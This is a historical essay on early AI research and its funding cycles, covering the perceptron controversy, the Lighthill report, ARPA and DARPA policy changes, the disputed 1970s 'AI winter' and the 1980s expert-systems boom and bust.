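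Nelson also found some satisfied users. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used uncorrected machine translations from Russian for two years. These cost no less than human translations, but they arrived much sooner, and specialists could put up with the grammar. A blog post by the translation company Pangeanic calls the report's impact exaggerated in some respects and notes that Wayne State University, among others, continued its research. Machine translation shrank severely, but it was only one part of AI, and the laboratories that Minsky and McCarthy ran were doing well in the same years.

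### The perceptron

In January 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed the perceptron, a machine that would learn to recognise patterns. It was an early neural network, and the US Navy paid for much of the work. In the report that Chauvet quotes, Rosenblatt expected that such devices would eventually be capable of "concept formation, language translation, collation of military intelligence" and reasoning. In a later demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported afterwards, in July 1958, that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

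Rosenblatt's machine had a grid of 400 light sensors, connected by fixed, mostly random wires to a middle layer of units. Only the connections from the middle layer to the output could change. Each output unit switched on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. The machine strengthened a unit's connections from active inputs when the unit wrongly stayed off, and weakened them when it wrongly switched on. If any set of strengths could sort all the examples correctly, this procedure was certain to find one in a finite number of steps. The guarantee did not apply to problems that no set of strengths could solve.

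Exclusive-or is the simplest such problem. It asks for a 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit receives inputs x₁ and x₂ through connections of strength w₁ and w₂, and gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. It must then satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | θ ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
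| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of strengths and threshold meets all four conditions, so no amount of training can find one.

Three units in two layers can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit switches on if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. Another switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both are. A third unit subtracts the second result from the first and switches on if the difference exceeds 0.5. The difficulty was getting a machine to find such an arrangement. Rosenblatt's procedure compares a unit's output with the correct one, but the machine isn't given correct outputs for the middle units. Backpropagation later solved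 this problem.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved more than the exclusive-or result for which the book is remembered. Rosenblatt's machine had a middle layer of fixed units, and it could compute exclusive-or if one of them happened to combine the two inputs in the right way. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of a picture the middle units must be connected to. They showed that a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one middle unit is connected to every point in the picture. (Exclusive-or is the case with two points.) Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece requires some middle unit to be connected to more and more points as the picture gets larger. To solve these problems for larger pictures, a perceptron would therefore need units with more connections, as well as more units.

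These were theorems about machines with one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert also judged, from intuition rather than proof, that extending the research to more layers would be "sterile". AlexNet, which had eight layers of learned connections, showed that this judgement was wrong.

### Whether the book killed neural networks

The usual account is that the book ended research on neural networks for more than a decade. Chauvet largely accepts this and calls the book the "death spell" for Rosenblatt's idea. Papert (1988) wrote that the standard history gave him a part in "a romantic story" that resembled a fairy tale, though he acknowledged that he was not a neutral witness.

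In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) set out to explain how one reading of *Perceptrons* became official. On that reading, Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to give them up. Olazaran argues that this interpretation took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority, and its proponents needed to justify its position. He maintains that researchers at the time could reasonably have read the same results in different ways. The official history changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

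The order of events supports him, since the dispute he describes took place in the late 1950s and early 1960s, well before the book. An earlier study, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993), describes separately how neural network research ended in three groups: Rosenblatt's, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford and one at the Stanford Research Institute. By the mid-1960s Widrow's group had moved on to filters that adapt to changing signals, and the institute's researchers were turning to a robot that planned its actions with symbolic AI. The book was published in 1969, so it can't have caused either group to leave the field.

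The money had also gone elsewhere. ARPA, the defence research agency, began funding AI in the early 1960s and, according to Haigh, reportedly spent more on it than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, where Minsky and McCarthy worked on symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff managed information science at the Navy's research office. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a second-hand source, Olazaran quotes him on how much more support ARPA gave symbolic AI than the Navy gave Rosenblatt.

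Neural networks lost support for technical reasons as well as financial ones. Nobody then had a good way to train several layers, and researchers who had spent years on the problem had sound reasons to try something else. Meanwhile, symbolic programs were proving theorems. This technical obstacle and ARPA's preference for symbolic AI had probably weakened the field before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, and the book then discouraged people from returning to it. Readers treated its proof about single-layer networks and its guess about multilayer ones as a proof about all neural networks.

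Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, and a few small groups continued neural network research with little money for the rest of the decade. The symbolic AI laboratories had made promises at least as large as his, but they kept ARPA's generous support until the agency changed its rules in the early 1970s.

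## The Lighthill report, the US defence cuts and the disputed winter of the 1970s

In Britain, AI researchers depended on the Science Research Council, the main sponsor of university science. By the early 1970s the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's opinion before it decided what to support. He asked Sir James Lighthill. (Many accounts say that Parliament ordered the report, but Lighthill names the council's chairman in his opening paragraphs.)

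Lighthill was an expert on the flow of air and water, and he held the Cambridge chair that Stephen Hawking took over in 1979. He had never worked on AI and offered only the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and asking questions. The historian Jon Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for?* that Lighthill charged the council for 39 days' work. Lighthill finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey the next year with four replies. In that volume, *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) argue over his conclusions.

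### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, was work on machines to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or translating. In category C, researchers used computer models to study the brain and behaviour, and could compare the models with data from biology and psychology. Category B was everything in between, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device that mimics human abilities without trying to do a useful job, so a chess program counted.

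Lighthill thought that categories A and C had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the likely structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. It succeeded because its makers had built a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. He found discouragement almost everywhere in category B, and wrote that a general-purpose problem solver "seems as remote as ever". He also suggested, tentatively, that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth.

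Researchers' promises were no more modest than Simon's and Minsky's had been. Lighthill reported that "able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed people by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the record of earlier ones.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to face up to the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. The combinatorial explosion is the extremely fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program that has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead must consider b^d sequences. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves. The table shows how many sequences a program must examine if it considers all 30, or only the five that look best, and how long this takes a computer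 that examines a million sequences a second, a generous speed for 1972.

| Moves ahead, counting both players | All 30 moves | Time | Best five moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | Under a second | 25 | Under a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | Under a second | 625 | Under a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes | 15,625 | Under a second |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days | 390,625 | Under a second |
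| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years | 9.8 million | 10 seconds |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further ahead in the same time, so faster machines alone would not make it practical to try every possible move.

The last two columns show the usual remedy, a rule for picking out promising moves, called a heuristic. It makes the search manageable but may discard the best move. Lighthill objected that the knowledge in such rules comes from people. The best chess programs played about as well as an English county club player, and he credited this mostly to the programmers' understanding of chess.

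Lighthill made the same argument about the most admired AI program of the day, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd had written for his doctorate at MIT. It could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English, obey commands to stack them, and query commands that were ambiguous or impossible. Lighthill praised it at length in a postscript. But a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to make the method unworkable in a much larger world.

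### The replies and the television debate

The British scientists who replied were divided over Lighthill's criticism. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended the field. He wanted B to stand for "basic research", because its aim was to discover what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and he thought A and C would run out of ideas and trained people without it. But he judged much of the British work to be about seven years behind that of the leading American laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who said he was no expert in AI, basically agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, accepted most of the criticism. He thought the subject's main value was in explaining human thought and suggested calling that study "cognitive science".

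In May 1973 Lighthill defended his views at the Royal Institution in London, in a debate for the BBC television series *Controversy*. The proposition was that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. His opponents were Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh; Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie; and John McCarthy, who had come from Stanford.

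McCarthy answered more fully in a written review, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that the three categories left out the main scientific purpose of AI, which was to study problem solving in its own right. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", so researchers can study looking ahead without studying either brains or products. One of Lighthill's favourite comparisons was with an automatic system, built by conventional engineers, that landed aircraft more safely than pilots did. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

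McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to deal with it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Lighthill's objection that heuristics worked only in narrow areas where people had supplied the knowledge. McCarthy agreed that nobody yet had a good general way to represent knowledge in a program.

McCarthy acknowledged other faults in the field. He wrote that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of supposedly universal methods had published predictions that failed. He bet £250 of his own money that chess programs would improve on amateur standard by 1978, and lost to David Levy, a chess player whom Lighthill had consulted. He judged that AI overall had been "only moderately successful", which was fairly close to Lighthill's view. They disagreed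 mainly about whether a science with moderate results and no immediate use deserved public money.

### Whether Edinburgh was the target

Michie's department was part of Britain's most important centre for AI, and it was in trouble before Lighthill started his report. Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory had founded a joint department in 1966 with a large grant from the council. Gregory left in 1970, and the university then divided the joint department into four groups under a steering committee. According to a history on the University of Edinburgh's website, the council had learned that the senior members were getting on badly. Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most US researchers used.

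Agar shows from archival papers that the council gave Lighthill guidance before he began, although the report was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes this as "quite a strong steer" about what the report was expected to find. Lighthill mentions that the published version leaves out all his specific comments on British research, so the council had received a more pointed version than the public did. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

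Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The council probably had Edinburgh in mind, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone told Lighthill what to conclude. The 1982 letter is about what the report achieved, and Lighthill wrote it ten years later to defend his work. By Agar's own explanation, Lighthill may have been sincere. All his life he believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, and he had once held back a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. The council could probably have predicted his view of general-purpose robots when it chose him.

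Agar also concludes, noting the irony, that Lighthill must have taken his categories, directly or indirectly, from Michie. In a report to the council in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them.

### What Britain lost and kept

The council stopped supporting Edinburgh's robot work, although the university's robot, Freddy, had just learned to assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Michie continued with a small research unit of his own. Confidence in AI among British academics and funders collapsed and stayed low for most of a decade, and new projects became hard to start. The government did not support AI on a large scale again until 1983.

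AI research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex after the report, contrary to accounts that say the report ended the field in Britain. Edinburgh eventually got access to a DEC-10, and in 1977 researchers there completed a fast version of the programming language Prolog for it. When the council's successor reconsidered AI in 1982, Needham was one of two advisers who recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, nine years after he had sided with Lighthill. Britain lost ambitious robotics and several years of growth, but it kept a smaller field that could expand when money returned.

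### ARPA's rules change

American researchers had enjoyed much easier terms. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who set up ARPA's computing office in 1962, believed in funding people rather than projects. He gave large sums to a few groups he trusted, without formal competition or specific deliverables. The system depended on close connections. Licklider had taught at MIT, gave MIT a great deal of ARPA's money, returned there to run the project that money paid for, and later went back to ARPA. Haigh calls this "a little too cozy by modern standards" but credits the approach with spectacular results, including the beginnings of the internet.

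During the Vietnam War, Congress became worried about the military's influence on universities. Sources disagree about which law changed ARPA's practice. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while others point to a 1969 amendment named after Senator Mike Mansfield. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies the amendment as section 203 of Public Law 91-121. The amendment barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function.

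The 1969 law is the better answer. Haigh does not name a statute, and he links his date to the agency's change of name from ARPA to DARPA, which had already happened in March 1972. But the law can't explain the cuts by itself, because Congress softened its wording a year later and ARPA began an ambitious new AI programme in 1971. The law required managers to give military reasons for their spending, and some applied this more strictly than others. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, was strict. He expected researchers to explain in every proposal what they were trying to do, what difference success would make and how to measure progress. Licklider had rarely asked Minsky or McCarthy these questions.

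### Teaching computers to understand speech

Speech Understanding Research, a programme that began in 1971, shows how the terms had changed. It had a five-year deadline and measurable targets. A system had to understand continuous speech from several speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. In 1972, Lighthill wrote that large spending on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted".

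Three organisations demonstrated systems in 1976: Carnegie Mellon University, which had two; the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman; and the System Development Corporation, working with the Stanford Research Institute. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the targets. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of the test sentences.

Harpy did this by avoiding most of the combinatorial explosion. Before anyone spoke, its makers combined all the sentences the system would accept, and the ways of pronouncing them, into one large network. Harpy then searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound, keeping only the most promising paths at each moment. The grammar allowed an average of about 33 words at each point, so Harpy almost never had to choose among all 1,011. It would not recognise a sentence that put the same words in an order the grammar did not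 allow.

DARPA had wanted a system that could take commands from a pilot, and some of its staff felt cheated by one that accepted only certain sentences. According to one common account, the agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract with Carnegie Mellon in 1974. That is hard to reconcile with the demonstrations of 1976, which came at the end of the planned five years. Harpy met the written targets but not the hopes behind them, and DARPA's managers remembered those hopes, rather than the targets, when they decided against a second programme. Commercial speech recognition later relied on statistical methods that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had explored in the same years.

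The best-known description of the cuts comes from Hans Moravec, who was building robots at Stanford in the 1970s and spoke to Daniel Crevier for a history of AI published in 1993. He said that researchers had been "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". By his account, they had promised DARPA too much, and when they delivered less they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He recalled some DARPA staff talking of teaching certain people a lesson by cutting their contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing. His account fits what Heilmeier was demanding, but it is a second-hand memory from many years later and doesn't establish how many laboratories suffered such cuts.

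Lighthill's report probably had little to do with the US cuts. The US law came three years before he finished it, and DARPA's managers had their own reasons to be impatient. American researchers did take the report seriously, and a week after the debate eleven of them, from Stanford, MIT and two other institutions, wrote to Flowers about it. But Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory had any wide effect abroad.

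### Haigh's case against a first winter

Many histories combine the British and American cuts into a first AI winter, usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this winter never happened. He traces the idea more to online summaries than to historians' research, and he tested it with two measures of how the field was doing.

The first measure is membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership therefore grew by about 23% a year in the supposed depth of the winter, compared with roughly 19% a year between 1969 and 1973. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The second measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection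 of digitised books. Use of the phrase stalled in the mid-1960s, when AI funding was most generous, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

Other evidence is consistent with this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, report that seven textbooks on AI appeared between 1971 and 1977, which suggests that more universities were teaching it.

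The phrase count is the weaker of Haigh's two measures. It includes uses in books that attacked AI, several of which appeared in those years. Use of "cybernetics" and "automata" also fell sharply over the same period, so some writers may have switched to a newer name for similar work. The membership figures are stronger evidence, but they measure interest rather than spending, for which Haigh gives no figures. Joining SIGART cost little, and students and company programmers could join without ever receiving a research grant.

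Growth in membership could even have made the shortage of money worse. Between 1973 and 1978, American prices rose by almost half and the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled. If total funding for AI had stayed the same in dollars, it would have lost about a third of its value, leaving about a quarter as much for each person. Actual funding may have risen or fallen, but this example shows how people in a quickly growing field could remember being short of money.

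Haigh has a good explanation for those memories. ARPA's largest contracts had gone to only a few institutions, so the losses fell mainly on them, and their staff and former students later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Researchers at other universities had no ARPA contracts to lose. They could also apply to other sponsors, because the US government funded computing research through several separate agencies, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). As DARPA became more demanding, the National Science Foundation increasingly took over responsibility for basic research.

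Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a winter for the field as a whole, if a winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest. Edinburgh and DARPA's favoured laboratories did lose funding, but AI gained members, students and textbooks over the decade, so "winter" is a misleading name for it. Lighthill had predicted that category B would lose its prestige and then its funding, and that within 25 years the field would split into engineering and the study of the brain. In 1979, seven years after he wrote, American researchers founded a national society with "artificial intelligence" in its name.

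## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s and the winter that followed

Lighthill had objected that AI programs worked only where people supplied the knowledge. Many AI researchers in the 1970s took the same fact more hopefully, as a reason to collect more knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the work on DENDRAL, built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow problem. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Feigenbaum insisted, and still insists, that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a good professional.

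### From rules to a conclusion

An expert system has two main parts, a set of rules and a program called the inference engine that applies them. Here are three invented rules for putting together a computer:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If the order includes a controller and the main cabinet has no room for it, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet, add a cable to connect it to the first.

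Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose cabinet is full. At first only the first rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The second rule then applies, so the engine adds a cabinet. This makes the third rule apply, and the engine adds a cable between the cabinets. The three rules together produce this result, even though nobody wrote a rule that this disk drive requires a cable between cabinets.

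Researchers call this forward chaining, because the program goes from facts to conclusions. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, chained backwards. It took a possible diagnosis, looked for rules that would establish it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. Medical rules are rarely certain, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a number showing how strongly the evidence supported it. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths c₁ and c₂, it combined them as

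c = c₁ + c₂(1 − c₁).

Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.8. The formula is simple, but it counts the same evidence twice if both rules depend on one symptom.

Nothing in MYCIN's inference engine was specific to medicine, so its makers removed the medical rules to create an empty "shell" that people could fill with rules about another subject. A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced its reasoning back to the faulty rule and asked the expert how to correct it. This was slow, and MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years, or about 24 rules per person-year, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

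### XCON and what it saved

The most persuasive example of an expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to prepare orders for its VAX computers. DEC built each VAX to order from many parts, and a missing cable could delay installation. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the company tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job before asking John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University for help.

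*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how XCON, originally called R1, took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the finished system. XCON avoided the combinatorial explosion because its rules could determine the right next step at each point, so it built a single acceptable design without backtracking. This worked because DEC's engineers knew a great deal about how the parts fitted together. It would not work on a problem that even an expert has to solve by trial and error.

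Haigh says the first release had 480 rules, while Polit, a DEC employee, gives a figure of about 750 on delivery in *R1 And Beyond*. They may have counted different kinds of rule. The number soon grew into the thousands. A University of Auckland text illustrates the "mind-numbing triviality" of the decisions with a rule about whether a disk fits into a cabinet.

Sources disagree about how much money this saved. Middlesex University says that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year. According to Haigh, DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system, and the University of Auckland text also gives $40 million a year. Some popular accounts say XCON saved $40 million over six years. That is too low if the $25 million figure is roughly right, because savings would then pass $40 million in less than two years.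 XCON had been in use for six years by 1986, so someone probably applied the annual figure to the whole period. The best reading is $40 million a year for more than one system, but that is DEC's own claim, and DEC had good reason to make its most famous program look successful.

XCON was also expensive to maintain. DEC kept introducing products that could require new rules or make old ones wrong. Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a figure Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC's own team. If each cost the company $150,000 a year, the total was about $9 million, which DEC could easily afford from its $40 million in savings. A company whose expert system saved $2 million a year could not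 have paid for a similar staff.

### Fear of Japan

Private investors heard about XCON and put money into start-ups that sold shells, advice and programming tools. One participant recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum helped found three, and John McDermott founded one. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both came out of MIT, sold Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language American researchers used for most AI programs.

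Other governments joined in because Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. This was a ten-year plan to build computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions at high speed, and would communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented it to Americans as a major economic threat and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future" (quoted by Haigh). His companies stood to benefit from such a programme, and many people doubted that the Japanese project would get far. But Japan had already overtaken the United States in making televisions and motorcycles, and politicians found the warning credible.

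| Programme | Years | Approximate budget | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | $400 million from the government | Parallel computers for logic programs |
| Strategic Computing, US | 1983–1993 | $1 billion on top of existing spending | Chips, parallel computers, AI and military demonstrations |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million from the government | Chips, software, ways of using computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" |

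Older accounts often put the Fifth Generation project's budget at $850 million. That figure dates from the start of the project and probably includes money that its planners hoped companies would add. The Alvey programme used a long name for expert systems, which let it fund them without calling them AI, a term that had been unpopular with British funders since Lighthill's report.

The $1 billion figure for Strategic Computing comes from Roland and Shiman's history, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The total covered more than AI research. DARPA's yearly support for its AI research programme was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million. Even if the extra $30 million had continued for all ten years, it would have come to $300 million, less than a third of the total. DARPA wanted better chips to make faster computers possible, and faster computers to run AI software that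 would guide vehicles, assist pilots and help admirals plan battles.

American companies formed a consortium of their own, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its most ambitious project was Cyc, led by Douglas Lenat, who thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. One of his examples was a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. Lenat planned to write down everyday knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that the first stage would take about 2,000 person-years.

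Haigh writes that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these numbers more likely describe the whole consortium. Four hundred people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years, but Cyc stayed at MCC for about a decade without becoming able to learn mainly by reading. A company took over the project in 1994, and Cyc's collection of rules has since grown to about 30 million.

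### The panel of 1984

In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, where companies were also exhibiting their products. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the printed record of the panel, contains his worst-case scenario for five years later, in which Strategic Computing had collapsed, the Fifth Generation had made no progress and every start-up had failed. Nobody could get money for AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

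Drew McDermott said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter", so the phrase was already in use, but the record does not show who coined it. It was a play on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott added that someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant the end of funding for nuclear weapons. His scenario is the most famous prediction of the AI winter, but he meant it as a warning and thought neither it nor a milder version very likely.

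The record doesn't list Marvin Minsky among the speakers, though popular histories often name him as one of the people who gave the warning. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist on the panel, mentions only that Minsky had been with him at another event that week.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most pessimistic panellist. He worried that large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior Defense Department officials when the groups disappointed them. He also said a DARPA representative had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. John McDermott, the creator of XCON, disagreed with the panel's premise. He thought customers who expected too much would learn what the technology could do and keep supporting it.

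An audience member then asked for other successful expert systems, since XCON was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several, but admitted he didn't know how much people used most of them or how much money they saved. This exchange is better evidence of trouble than any of the predictions, because it shows how few results the industry could point to when investment was near its height.

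Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought government funding would probably grow. When an audience member recalled the retreat from speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chance of a repeat at "nil". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the useful techniques would become ordinary software and researchers could go back to hard problems. A man from a large company said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down.

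### How much of the worst case came true

| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" and Strategic Computing collapses | The main vehicle drove itself, but DARPA cancelled it in 1988 and moved its attention to high-performance computing |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan immediately leaves computing | The project ended in 1992 with working machines but little commercial success, and Japan started another computing programme |
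| Every start-up fails | Most did, but a few survived |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments stopped making Lisp machines, but DEC and others went on using expert systems |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Expert systems lost much of their support, while speech recognition kept DARPA's |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

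The scenario got the direction right but was too bleak in almost every row. It also treated several events with different causes as one collapse.

Lisp machines failed mainly because of competition from cheaper computers. A company that sold a few thousand specialised machines had to recover the cost of designing their processors from those sales, while makers of general-purpose workstations could spread such costs over a much larger market. By about 1987, workstations could run Lisp well enough for most customers at a much lower price. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, but Symbolics lasted until 1993, so the industry declined more slowly than is commonly said. Customers who moved an expert system from a Lisp machine to an ordinary workstation were still using AI, so the collapse is good evidence against building special computers for Lisp, but not against the programs that ran on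 them. The Fifth Generation's logic machines faced much the same competition.

Expert-system software had problems that cheaper hardware couldn't solve. Haigh compares it with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies began as bold ideas in laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Relational databases became standard business tools and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Companies that bought expert-system software, however, had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. High expectations alone probably didn't ruin expert systems, since they would likely have done more damage to databases as well.

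DARPA tried to make a general-purpose shell for building expert systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA chose two Californian companies with links to Feigenbaum, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the tools. IntelliCorp had begun as IntelliGenetics, a genetics software business. Roland and Shiman quote Harvey Newquist, who wrote a history of the AI industry, as saying that the company's first shell went on sale "just as IntelliGenetics was running out of money".

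Neither company produced the general tool. Teknowledge's program, ABE, was late and lacked planned features, and IntelliCorp's researchers finished separate parts that did not work together. Both went back largely to building systems for one customer at a time. ABE was also written in Lisp, while General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, wanted programs in C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on converting ABE.

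The expert-systems part of DARPA's programme failed for technical reasons. DARPA had assumed that a lack of computing power was holding expert systems back, but *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that when powerful computers arrived, expert systems had no good use for them. MYCIN's rate of 24 rules a year supports this, since at that rate a system with 30,000 rules would need about 1,260 person-years. Better tools could reduce that, but faster processors would not speed up interviews with experts. It also gets harder to predict how a new rule will interact with the rest as the number of rules grows.

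DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was a large van-like machine that the aerospace company Martin Marietta developed near Denver. It used cameras and a laser range finder. In the summer of 1987 it drove across rough country along a route it had chosen, avoiding bushes, gullies and rocks. In its demonstration that November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, above its target of 10 km/h, and reached 20 km/h. It also steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

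The day after that demonstration, a review panel visited the site. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but complained that the programme was "too much demo-driven". To meet each deadline, the engineers had combined existing techniques that would work on the day, which left little time to try new ones from the laboratories. DARPA ended the series of demonstrations and kept the vehicle for other researchers to use, but few did. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and keeping the vehicle available would cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had no requirement for robot combat vehicles, and one officer objected that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988.

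The vehicle had met its targets but still lost its funding, partly because it was far from useful on a battlefield and partly because of its cost and the lack of a military customer. After the cancellation, Carnegie Mellon kept working on its own self-driving van, Navlab, and by 1991 DARPA had started new projects on unmanned ground vehicles.

Budget politics affected all of DARPA's AI work. The National Research Council notes that most US federal support for the field came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, so a change in the department's priorities could do a lot of damage. In 1986, a budget crisis ended plans for further Navlab vehicles. DARPA still renewed its contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp that year, so the shortage of money can't be the whole reason it later let them lapse.

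The other reason was Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University who took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He had argued in print that AI had found no general principles, and that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for particular problems. On his first trip to the west coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each contractor stood at the other and had fifteen minutes to justify the funding. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, told Roland and Shiman that it was "Kafkaesque". Schwartz did not cancel the two companies' contracts on the spot, but he made clear that there would be no more.

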